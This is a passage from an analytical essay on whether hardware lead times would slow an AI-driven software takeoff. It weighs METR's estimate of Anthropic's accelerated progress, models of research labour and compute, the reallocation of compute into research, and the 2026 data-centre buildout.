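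Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers speed up. The removed material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of particular bottlenecks, which an outsider would most want to see when testing the second premise.

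### How much faster progress became

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speed-up were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The publicly checkable part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

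The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

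The trend might also include a one-time jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's data and shows that they also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump alone fits less well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. That is hard to argue when unreleased models are included, which raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

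A real speed-up therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain enough to affect the rest of the analysis. A speed-up of 1.1 times would need little explanation, but one of 2.9 times would be extraordinary.

### What caused it

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute may well have kept growing, but it did not grow unusually fast, so the remaining explanation is better software, broadly defined.

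METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration still under way in October 2026, and thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Brinsa reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but now tried far more. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so the evidence mostly concerns AI that helps human researchers.

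Another possible explanation for the speed-up is that Anthropic benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did, without any acceleration from AI assistance. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed this on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's assessment came out. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If reasoning had doubled the pace at the frontier and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did originally, but each company has sped up only once.

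Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this explanation some support. On three of its four measures, progress had sped up, and the trend for reasoning models was about two to three times as steep as for other models. That difference is large enough to account for all of Anthropic's acceleration.

METR and nostalgebraist may disagree more about why the pace stayed high through 2026 than about late 2025. The material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for attributing the later pace to AI. If nostalgebraist is right, the episode is little evidence of a feedback loop, but it still shows that a new training method can double a company's pace without faster growth in training compute.

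METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months. This is limited evidence against the second premise, because METR was forecasting progress at a company that expected to keep receiving chips. Its forecast might have been quite different for a company whose chip deliveries had stopped.

### How much extra research labour a doubling requires

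If AI did double the pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is a METR employee but did not work on the assessment.

Software is only one source of progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to make up the whole difference. Suppose overall progress becomes *p* times as fast and software used to supply a share *w* of it. Then

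software speed-up = 1 + (p − 1)/w

For a doubling of overall progress, this gives a factor of 3 for software if software used to supply half of it and 2.5 if software supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Research labour is likewise only one input to software progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of software progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If experiment compute follows its previous trend, doubling the pace requires 4 times the labour, and tripling it requires 9 times.

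Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Human hiring continues at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary increase in labour after several months might be about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less.

A tenfold increase here means that each researcher gets ten days of work done each calendar day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many staff. Ryan Greenblatt calls this "serial labor acceleration" in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written before METR's assessment. At the time, he thought it very unlikely that the true figure at Anthropic was as high as 4.

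Cotra points out that a tenfold increase is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In October they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But the reports came from informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

The match also depends on which estimate of the overall speed-up one uses. The table applies the first two steps of Cotra's method to METR's estimates, assuming that extra labour caused all of the acceleration and that software previously accounted for between half and two-thirds of progress.

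| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Labour needed, before diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 to 2.8 times | 5.5 to 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 3.9 to 4.8 times | 15 to 23 times |

If the estimate of 1.4 is right, researchers need to be only about three times as productive, and the staff's answers are far too high. Because the software speed-up is squared, a moderate disagreement about benchmarks becomes a large one about how much AI raises researchers' productivity.

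The allowance for diminishing returns is even less certain. Suppose the exponent β in the growth equation is 0.5, as in the earlier examples, and the pace of software progress is proportional to research effort. Each doubling of software efficiency beyond the old trend then slows progress by a factor of 1.41, and compensating takes twice the labour. If efficiency normally grows 2.5-fold a year, a full year at 2.5 times the usual pace produces about two extra doublings. The labour required then rises from about 6 times to about 25 times. Cotra's tenfold figure is more plausible if AI has driven the acceleration for only several months, which would also fit METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025.

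All these calculations hold experiment compute to its old path. If it grew faster, Anthropic needed less labour to reach the same pace.

### Whether experiment compute grew too

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that finding doesn't cover the compute Anthropic uses for research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (28 November 2026), Tadepalli argues that research compute probably did grow faster, because AI gave the company a strong reason to expand it.

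Tadepalli uses a function that Greenblatt had proposed, close to Cotra's but with slightly more weight on labour:

software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × R&D compute<sup>0.45</sup>

If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas to test, so each chip becomes more valuable. If the price per chip stays the same however many the company buys, it gains most by tripling its R&D compute as well. Software progress then becomes 3<sup>0.55</sup> × 3<sup>0.45</sup> = 3 times as fast. The productivity gain alone would have made it only 1.8 times as fast.

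Based on the exponents, labour gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that applying this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI reduces AI's share to 44% and gives R&D compute 36%. The remaining 20% has other causes.

Some of METR's interviews fit this account. One researcher said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked, which takes compute. Another said they were no longer limited by code, only by ideas and compute. But the second remark fits either view, because a researcher would also run short of compute if the company had *not* expanded it in step with the extra labour.

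The weakest assumption is that the next chip always costs the same. Anthropic can get more R&D compute by buying or renting chips, or by diverting them from training and serving customers. It would presumably use the cheapest source first.

We can test how much this matters with the same function. Let the cost of the next unit be proportional to C<sup>ε</sup>, where C is R&D compute and ε (epsilon) describes how steeply the cost rises. A company that values each further unit of progress equally will add compute until the last unit costs as much as it is worth. R&D compute then grows in proportion to labour<sup>0.55/(0.55 + ε)</sup>, and of the combined effect of labour and compute, AI's share is

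(0.55 + ε)/(1 + ε)

The table shows the results when AI makes researchers four times as productive. In the last column, other causes account for 20% of the acceleration, as in Tadepalli.

| Rise in the cost of the next unit when R&D compute doubles | Growth in R&D compute beyond its old path | AI's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 44% |
| 15% | 2.8 times | 50% |
| 50% | 2 times | 57% |
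| 100% | 1.6 times | 62% |
| 150% | 1.5 times | 64% |
| The company adds no compute | None | 80% |

AI's share therefore stays below half only if the cost rises by less than about 15% with each doubling. A rise that small seems unlikely for 2026, when chips were scarce and rents were rising. Anthropic had money to spend. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. But few spare chips were for sale, so the company could expand its research mainly by outbidding others or serving fewer customers.

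Tadepalli accepts that the cost probably rises, and calculates that it would have to rise about 2.5-fold per doubling for AI's share to reach 80%. The formula above gives nearly the same figure if labour and compute explain the entire acceleration. If other causes explain a fifth of it, the same 2.5-fold rise gives AI a share of only 64%. AI's share is also lower if labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than this function assumes, in which case Tadepalli puts the share below 75% even if the cost quadruples with each doubling.

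METR's estimate could still be right if Anthropic was slow to move compute into research. AI's share could be 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by this, because leading laboratories pay close attention to how they allocate compute. A much larger exponent on labour would also make METR's estimate more plausible, but Epoch AI's estimates indicate that companies spend less on research staff than on R&D compute, which suggests an exponent below 0.55.

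The post has attracted little discussion, so the main objections are still the ones Tadepalli raises and answers. Part of the disagreement may be about how to assign credit. If Anthropic added compute only because AI had made experiments easier to run, METR could reasonably credit AI with the effect of the added compute as well as its own. But determining whether a chip shortage would have slowed Anthropic requires separating the two effects.

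Even on Tadepalli's figures, a compute shortage would not have stopped the acceleration. If overall progress doubled in speed and extra R&D compute supplied 36% of the change, progress without that compute would have been about 2<sup>0.64</sup> ≈ 1.6 times as fast as before. If extra compute supplied 16%, as it does when the cost rises 2.5-fold per doubling, progress would have been about 1.8 times as fast. Both calculations assume that R&D compute kept growing at its old rate. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have sped up less, but neither METR's evidence nor Tadepalli's function is enough to estimate how much less.

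### What it implies for a software-only takeoff

Progress can be faster today without continuing to accelerate. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the two by dividing the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better models.

Davidson revised the first stage most because, if METR is right, research labour rose far more than he would have expected from about two years' worth of capabilities progress. He made a smaller upward revision to the third stage because some of the recent progress seems to have come from AI becoming easier to improve. The less of the acceleration one attributes to AI, the more one should revise the third stage upward, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew unusually fast.

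A shortage of experiment compute would slow the loop at the second stage, and Davidson revised his view of that stage only slightly. In the first version of the post, on 12 November, he wrote that the doubling "rules out" the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. Six days later he wrote only that the doubling counts against the most extreme view, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. He still finds it plausible that compute will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace.

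The more cautious version is better supported, as the CES function from the discussion of compute bottlenecks shows. Suppose the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, labour and compute have equal weights, and AI gives Anthropic 12 times its previous research labour. If R&D compute stays on its previous path, software progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast, which is too slow to double overall progress. With 50% more R&D compute, it becomes about 2.7 times as fast, which could be enough. A severe bottleneck could therefore be consistent with the doubling if compute rose modestly above its previous path, and nobody outside Anthropic has measured whether it did.

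Davidson also notes that the speed-up does not test whether many algorithms help only at larger scale, because Anthropic never had to keep its training runs at a fixed size. Overall, he thinks a software intelligence explosion has become more likely but is "far from inevitable".

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, reacted much more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues infer from METR's estimates that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have (roughly 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 80% of a doubling). Even the most aggressive of their previous forecasts, made less than three months earlier, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

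They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Their methods need different assumptions:

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption |
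|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues but automation does not increase it |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 | The trend continues without further acceleration |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point helps research | July or December 2027 | July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, December if the staff's reports are accurate |
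| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and grow exponentially |
| Use a simple model by Davidson | 2027 | A software-only takeoff happens |
| Fit the group's full model to METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) | AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods start from the same few months of Anthropic's data, and Davidson's model assumes the software-only takeoff whose likelihood is in question. The earliest date depends heavily on how recently the speed-up began. When Lifland and colleagues also assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, their model predicts a later date, because AI's contribution must then have grown more slowly than it usually does in the model.

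They have no settled explanation for why their old model was so wrong. A model that gives an observation less than a 4% chance may be faulty, but the observation may also be too high. If AI accounts for 44% of a doubling, it speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.4, and fitting the model to that figure would presumably give a later date. The simple extrapolations seem to depend less on the cause of the speed-up, since they mostly extend a trend. But if growing R&D compute helped produce that trend, they also assume that this growth will continue.

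Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam compared forecasts of how long a task AI can complete against data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from index scores were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. This is consistent with METR's estimate, which concerns the speed of progress on well-specified tasks, but it is a reason to doubt that such progress will lead to full automation of research by 2027.

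### Software-only, compute-assisted or undetermined

Anthropic's speed-up was not software-only. A software-only takeoff would continue if chip deliveries stopped, but Anthropic kept receiving chips throughout. Every hour of work by its coding agents also took inference compute that the company could have used for experiments or sold to customers.

Extra compute probably contributed to the speed-up, since a company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has good reason to give them more chips. The evidence doesn't settle whether the speed-up required extra compute. METR's evidence makes it unlikely that Anthropic needed faster growth in training compute, and even Tadepalli's figures imply a considerable speed-up if R&D compute had stayed on its old path. This weakens the second premise for a speed-up of about twofold. It does not show that software progress alone could take AI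 from there to the point of no return, because a shortage of experiments could appear at three or five times the old pace even if it was not noticeable at twice that pace.

Quarterly figures for Anthropic's experiment compute since early 2024 would settle much of this. If experiment compute kept growing at its old rate while progress doubled, AI labour substituted for compute more than many economists would have expected. If it grew two or three times faster than before, most of the case against a bottleneck disappears. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety work, which might have supplied some of these figures, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped the check partway through.

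## Moving existing computing power into AI research

Even if a takeoff needs more compute, a company might not have to wait for new hardware. It could move chips from serving customers to research within days. The third premise of the hardware-delay argument is that developers cannot get enough compute this way. Whether that is true depends largely on how much of their compute already goes to research.

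### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving customers, so research and development received roughly 70% of the total. The estimate relies on press reports of OpenAI's spending and projections, and Epoch AI warns that such numbers are quite uncertain.

Anthropic's split in 2025 seems to have been similar. It reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to mean all its research compute. It also had $4.5 billion in revenue at a gross margin of 40%, so serving customers cost about $2.7 billion. That puts research at about 60% of the total.

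Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 provided better figures. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their AI laboratories use only part of it. The companies use the rest for work such as ranking advertisements, recommending videos and serving Google's cloud customers. Neither company publishes the share of its compute that it uses for AI research, but that share could easily be well below Anthropic's.

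### A gain that happens only once

A company that raises the share of its compute used for research from 30% to 90% triples its research compute. If its total compute grows 2.2-fold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, the same increase would take log 3 / log 2.2 ≈ 1.4 years without the reallocation. Spending has grown faster since then. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If compute grew as fast as spending, it would triple in about ten months at Anthropic and a year at OpenAI.

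Tripling research compute would make software progress 3<sup>0.45</sup> ≈ 1.6 times as fast, using the exponent of 0.45 on research compute that Tadepalli used for Anthropic. But that exponent suits a company with roughly today's mix of researchers and chips. If AI researchers become so plentiful that only compute for experiments limits them, the CES function makes research effort proportional to compute, and tripling the compute triples the pace. Reallocation therefore speeds up progress most when research is short of compute, which is also when the hardware-delay argument is otherwise strongest.

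The company can do this only once because no share can exceed 100%. If research starts with a share *s*, its compute can grow by a factor of at most 1/*s*. After that, it grows only as fast as the company's total stock of chips. In the example, the company jumps 1.4 years ahead of its old path and stays that far ahead as long as it keeps buying chips at the old rate. Its software progress remains 1.6 times as fast as it would have been, but the company cannot raise that to 2.6 times by moving chips again.

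The table applies this ceiling to the spending figures, using the exponent of 0.45.

| Developer | Research share | Largest possible rise in research compute | Resulting pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 70% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | More than half, perhaps two-thirds | Less than 2 times, perhaps 1.5 | Less than 1.4 times, perhaps 1.2 |
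| Hypothetical company | 30% | 3.3 times | 1.7 times |

So the leading specialist developers have much less to gain from moving compute into research than the hypothetical company. Suppose the next stage of a takeoff needs ten times the present research compute, which takes 2.9 years at 2.2-fold annual growth. A company that starts with 30% of its compute in research could cut the wait to 1.4 years by moving the rest, while one that starts with two-thirds would still wait 2.4 years. But if the next stage needs only 40% more research compute, either company could get it without waiting.

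An agreement to slow AI down could leave companies using only a small share of their compute for AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers move compute out of work that makes AI more capable. In their illustration, that work's share of compute falls from 66% to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. Companies would still have the chips, so one that abandoned the agreement could multiply its capabilities research compute by 3.3 almost immediately, which is equal to about a year and a half of growth at the 2025 rate.

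Companies can also make a one-off shift of computing power within research. Before METR's assessment, Todd suggested that Anthropic's faster progress might come from an unusually large increase in training compute. Such an increase would bring capabilities forward, but not at a pace the company could sustain. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Todd's reasoning applies to any sudden change in how a company divides its chips.

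### Experiments or more AI researchers

A company that frees some chips can use them to run more experiments or more AI researchers. Running more researchers is easier, because chips that serve customers are already running models. Which use speeds up progress more depends on whether research labour or experiments are scarcer.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate compute, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That figure may include experiments the AI agents started, in which case a smaller share went to running the agents.

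Suppose, then, that AI has become able to do all the research, and that a company still uses 12% of its research compute to run AI researchers and 88% for experiments. With Tadepalli's exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, the best split is 55% and 45%. Switching to it gives the company 4.6 times as many AI researchers and about half as many experiments. Progress becomes

4.6<sup>0.55</sup> × 0.51<sup>0.45</sup> ≈ 1.7

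times as fast. That is more than Anthropic could gain by dropping every customer and spreading the chips over its existing research, and no customer would notice.

The true gain is probably smaller, because Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how much extra researchers help implies an exponent of only about 0.3 on labour. The best split is then 40% of compute for AI researchers and 60% for experiments, and the gain is only 1.2 times. The *Compute Forecast* published with the AI 2027 scenario also allocates more compute to experiments than to AI researchers. It projects that in 2027 the leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% to generate training data, and only 5 to 10% to run its AI researchers.

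Newer hardware may favour running AI researchers over running experiments. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold. A given increase in raw compute therefore now brings a larger increase in AI labour, which makes experiments more likely to become the scarce input.

### Ways to move compute, and how long each takes

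Nobody has measured most of these times, so the ones in the table are rough judgements.

| Route | Time | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten usage limits | Hours to days | Angry customers |
| Raise prices | Days to weeks | Existing contracts |
| Delay a training run | Days | A later product |
| Outbid other cloud customers | Weeks to months | Contracts that have not ended |
| Pool several developers' chips | Months, or longer for a merger | Competition law and incompatible systems |
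| Government direction | Weeks to months | Legal authority and court challenges |

Usage limits are the quickest way to free up chips because a company can change them with a software setting. The company would presumably start by limiting free users, who bring in the least money, and products that need many chips for little revenue. Raising prices works more slowly, but it drives away the customers who value the service least, so the company loses less revenue for each chip it recovers.

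Delaying a training run frees compute only for the length of the delay. In 2024, final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, so cancelling them all would have given other research only 11% more compute. The share may have risen since. In 2025 Epoch AI thought that developers could give training a larger share of their compute, and so keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years even if their total compute grew only 2.2-fold a year. Starting from a tenth of research compute, final training runs would then take about 23% after one year and about half after two. A laboratory using half its research compute for a single very large run could double its experiments by postponing that run.

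The remaining routes take compute from other companies, so a developer's own stock no longer limits how much it can use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of 12 to 16 million worldwide. Acquiring every AI chip in the world would therefore have given OpenAI seven to nine times as much compute. With the exponent of 0.45, that would make software progress about two and a half times as fast.

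AI developers have already begun to concentrate compute by outbidding other customers. *Dylan Patel* (2026), an interview by Dwarkesh Patel with the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are on course to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because they earn more from each chip than other buyers do. The two men also expect developers to move compute from serving customers to training as AI comes closer to improving itself. However, a developer trying to outbid other customers has to wait until their contracts end or pay them to leave, and this gets more expensive as fewer sellers remain.

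Rivals have also started renting chips to each other. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, has started renting out some of its data-centre capacity, including to Anthropic and Google. Its prospectus put Anthropic's payments for the Colossus 1 site in Memphis at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore have those chips back for its own research in three months, far sooner than it could build another data centre.

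Two leading developers could pool their compute, but a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025 would have less than doubled OpenAI's stock, because Anthropic had much less. A government could move more. In one ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, the American president uses emergency powers over industry to transfer compute from trailing companies to the leader, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. No government has tried this. Transferring the legal right to use the chips might take weeks, but the leader's engineers would then have to adapt their software to unfamiliar machines.

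### What holds companies back

Customers bring in far more revenue than the chips serving them cost. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. If less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill went to serving customers, each dollar of that compute earned more than $5.50 on average. Research would have to be worth more than that per dollar of compute to justify dropping a typical customer. The least profitable customers bring in much less per chip, though, so the company would lose little revenue by moving a few chips to research but a great deal by moving them all.

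A company could keep operating for some time after losing revenue. Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. At the third-quarter rate of compute spending, nearly $40 billion a year, that would cover about three years of compute without any customers, if the company had no other costs. A software-only takeoff might take less time than that.

Over several years, revenue would matter more. Anthropic has signed contracts for about $630 billion of infrastructure, by Tully's count, and cannot cancel 70% of that amount. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A company that drove its customers away might struggle to pay for the next data centre. In the 30% example, if reallocation stopped all further purchases, the company would have less research compute after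 1.4 years than if it had kept its customers and continued to grow.

But the same contracts make it easier to move chips into research. Anthropic has to pay for the chips whether or not customers use them, so if demand falls, giving the spare ones to researchers costs almost nothing extra. A sudden drop in sales could speed up research for a while.

Investors are unlikely to prevent Anthropic from switching computing power to AI research. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Investors have also had notice of the plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business, on the grounds that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. Shareholders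 who bought on that basis might welcome a shift towards research if they thought it was working.

The chips themselves are a harder limit to overcome. Large training runs need thousands of chips with fast connections between them, while a company can serve customers from many smaller sites. Chip designs also differ, and code written for one may run badly on another. Dean and Larsen's sample log of a developer's workloads includes two generations of Nvidia chips alongside Google's and Amazon's own. These limits matter less than they once did, because in the stage of training where a model practises on tasks, much of the work is running the model to produce attempts. Chips that have been serving customers can do that work, and they can also run AI researchers or small experiments.

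### Rationing as a warning sign

If a developer suddenly moved most of its serving compute into research, customers would notice at once, because usage limits would tighten, prices would rise and some products might disappear. These changes could alert outsiders to the shift, whereas a secret algorithm would give them no such sign.

However, developers already ration access for ordinary reasons. In March 2025, Altman announced temporary limits on ChatGPT's new image generator because of heavy demand. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that the company had moved compute from research to keep the feature running. Users therefore saw tighter limits while compute was leaving research, the opposite of what would happen in a takeoff. In August 2025, Anthropic introduced weekly limits on its coding tool, partly because some subscribers were running it around the clock. It has also switched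 Claude to shorter answers at busy times to save compute. With memory and advanced chips scarce through 2026, higher prices alone are weak evidence that developers are moving compute into research.

Rationing would be more informative if it came without a surge in demand, affected paying customers across all of a company's products, and continued after new data centres opened. Several developers rationing this way at once would be even stronger evidence, although a shared chip shortage could cause much the same pattern for a few months.

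A company willing to wait could avoid rationing by giving all its new chips to research. Suppose it uses a third of its compute for customers and holds that amount constant while its total compute quadruples in a year. The customers' share falls to about 8% and research rises to 92%, without any customer losing service. If total compute grew 2.2-fold instead, research would reach 85%. More efficient software could also let the company serve more people with the same chips. Outsiders might notice only that the company had stopped competing for new business, or that waiting lists were growing.

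Even obvious rationing would be a late sign, because it starts when the company moves its chips into research, so it can provide advance warning only of what the extra research leads to. If the point of no return is then six months away and ruling out an ordinary shortage takes a month, five months remain. A company that has already reached the sufficiency point may have no reason to ration at all.

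Direct figures on how companies allocate compute would be much better evidence than prices. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic says compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their allocation every two weeks and have an outside auditor check it. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. A jump in research's share from 66% to 90% would be clearly visible despite an error of that size. However, their sample disclosure counts both experiments and running AI researchers as capabilities research, so it would not reveal a company that kept the total constant while quadrupling its AI workforce. Regulators would need separate figures for the two uses.

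## Data centres built before they are needed

A company can avoid waiting for new hardware by moving chips it already has into research. It can also avoid most of the wait if it ordered the new hardware years ago, perhaps for another purpose. The fourth premise of the hardware-delay argument is that developers have not already ordered the compute a takeoff would need. Four technology companies plan to spend a combined $700 billion or more in 2026, much of it on data centres and chips, so the premise is at least partly false. How much this matters depends on how much compute is on order and when it will arrive.

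### How much of the lead time is left

A lead time gives warning only for the part that has not yet run:

remaining hardware warning = max(0, lead time − age of the order)

The age of a data centre order is the time from when a company placed it to the first clear sign that AI is speeding up its own development. If the data centre has a three-year lead time and the order is two years old, one year of warning is left. If the order is four years old, the data centre is already running and there is no warning.

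The parts of a data centre are ordered separately, and compute arrives only when the last one is in place. Suppose a building takes 24 months and the company started it 18 months before the sign. Chips take nine months, and the company has not ordered them yet. When the sign appears, the building needs six more months and the chips need nine, so outsiders have nine months of warning.

Companies usually install the chips last, and the chips cost more than everything else. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of a gigawatt of IT power, meaning power for the computing hardware, at about $38 billion. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of that, and construction for $12 billion. A company with a nearly finished building may therefore have used up most of the lead time after spending about a third of the money.

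The formula also applies to a particular amount of compute. If companies have already ordered enough compute to double their stock, there may be little warning left before it doubles. A tenfold increase would still take a full lead time, because they have not ordered the rest.

### Compute overhang

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described the danger of a compute overhang, a stock of compute larger than current software can exploit. They imagined computers getting cheaper while the software for human-level intelligence remained out of reach. Once someone wrote that software, people could copy it across all the cheap hardware, and AIs might soon outnumber humans. Nick Bostrom called this a "hardware overhang" in *Superintelligence* (2014) and treated it as one reason a takeoff might be fast.

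In these early accounts, the overhang was a by-product of general progress in computing. Companies are now building hardware specifically for AI, and the chips are in heavy use. In March 2026, rental companies had none to spare. But chips in heavy use can still form an overhang if better software would get much more out of them. If a breakthrough let each chip run ten times as many AI researchers, a company that had tripled its stock of chips beforehand would have 30 times as many researchers as it started with, instead of ten times as many.

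Early construction can therefore make a software-driven burst larger as well as shorten the wait for hardware. In 2023, Altman argued that a takeoff would be slower if it came soon, because there was little compute overhang yet. Each year of construction since then has weakened this argument.

### The buildout in late 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year. Quartz (2026) put the total for the same companies at $413 billion in 2025 and $224 billion in 2024. Early guidance for 2027 is higher again, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely. Some of this money is not for AI, since Amazon's total includes spending outside its cloud business.

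Purchase commitments are a better guide to future compute than capital spending, because they cover hardware that has not arrived yet. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. These commitments run over several years and include energy and inventory as well as computing equipment. Alphabet had another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Anthropic has similar commitments, with infrastructure contracts worth about $630 billion, though the two companies' figures may overlap because Anthropic's suppliers have to buy hardware to serve it.

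At the end of November, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is about 11 gigawatts. These sites hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, but the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count 60 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction and expect about 50 gigawatts to open in 2027. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold up to 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run.

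The largest site now running is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.2 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the five that will be largest when complete:

| Site | Final IT power (gigawatts) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2.3 | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1.9 | 2028 |
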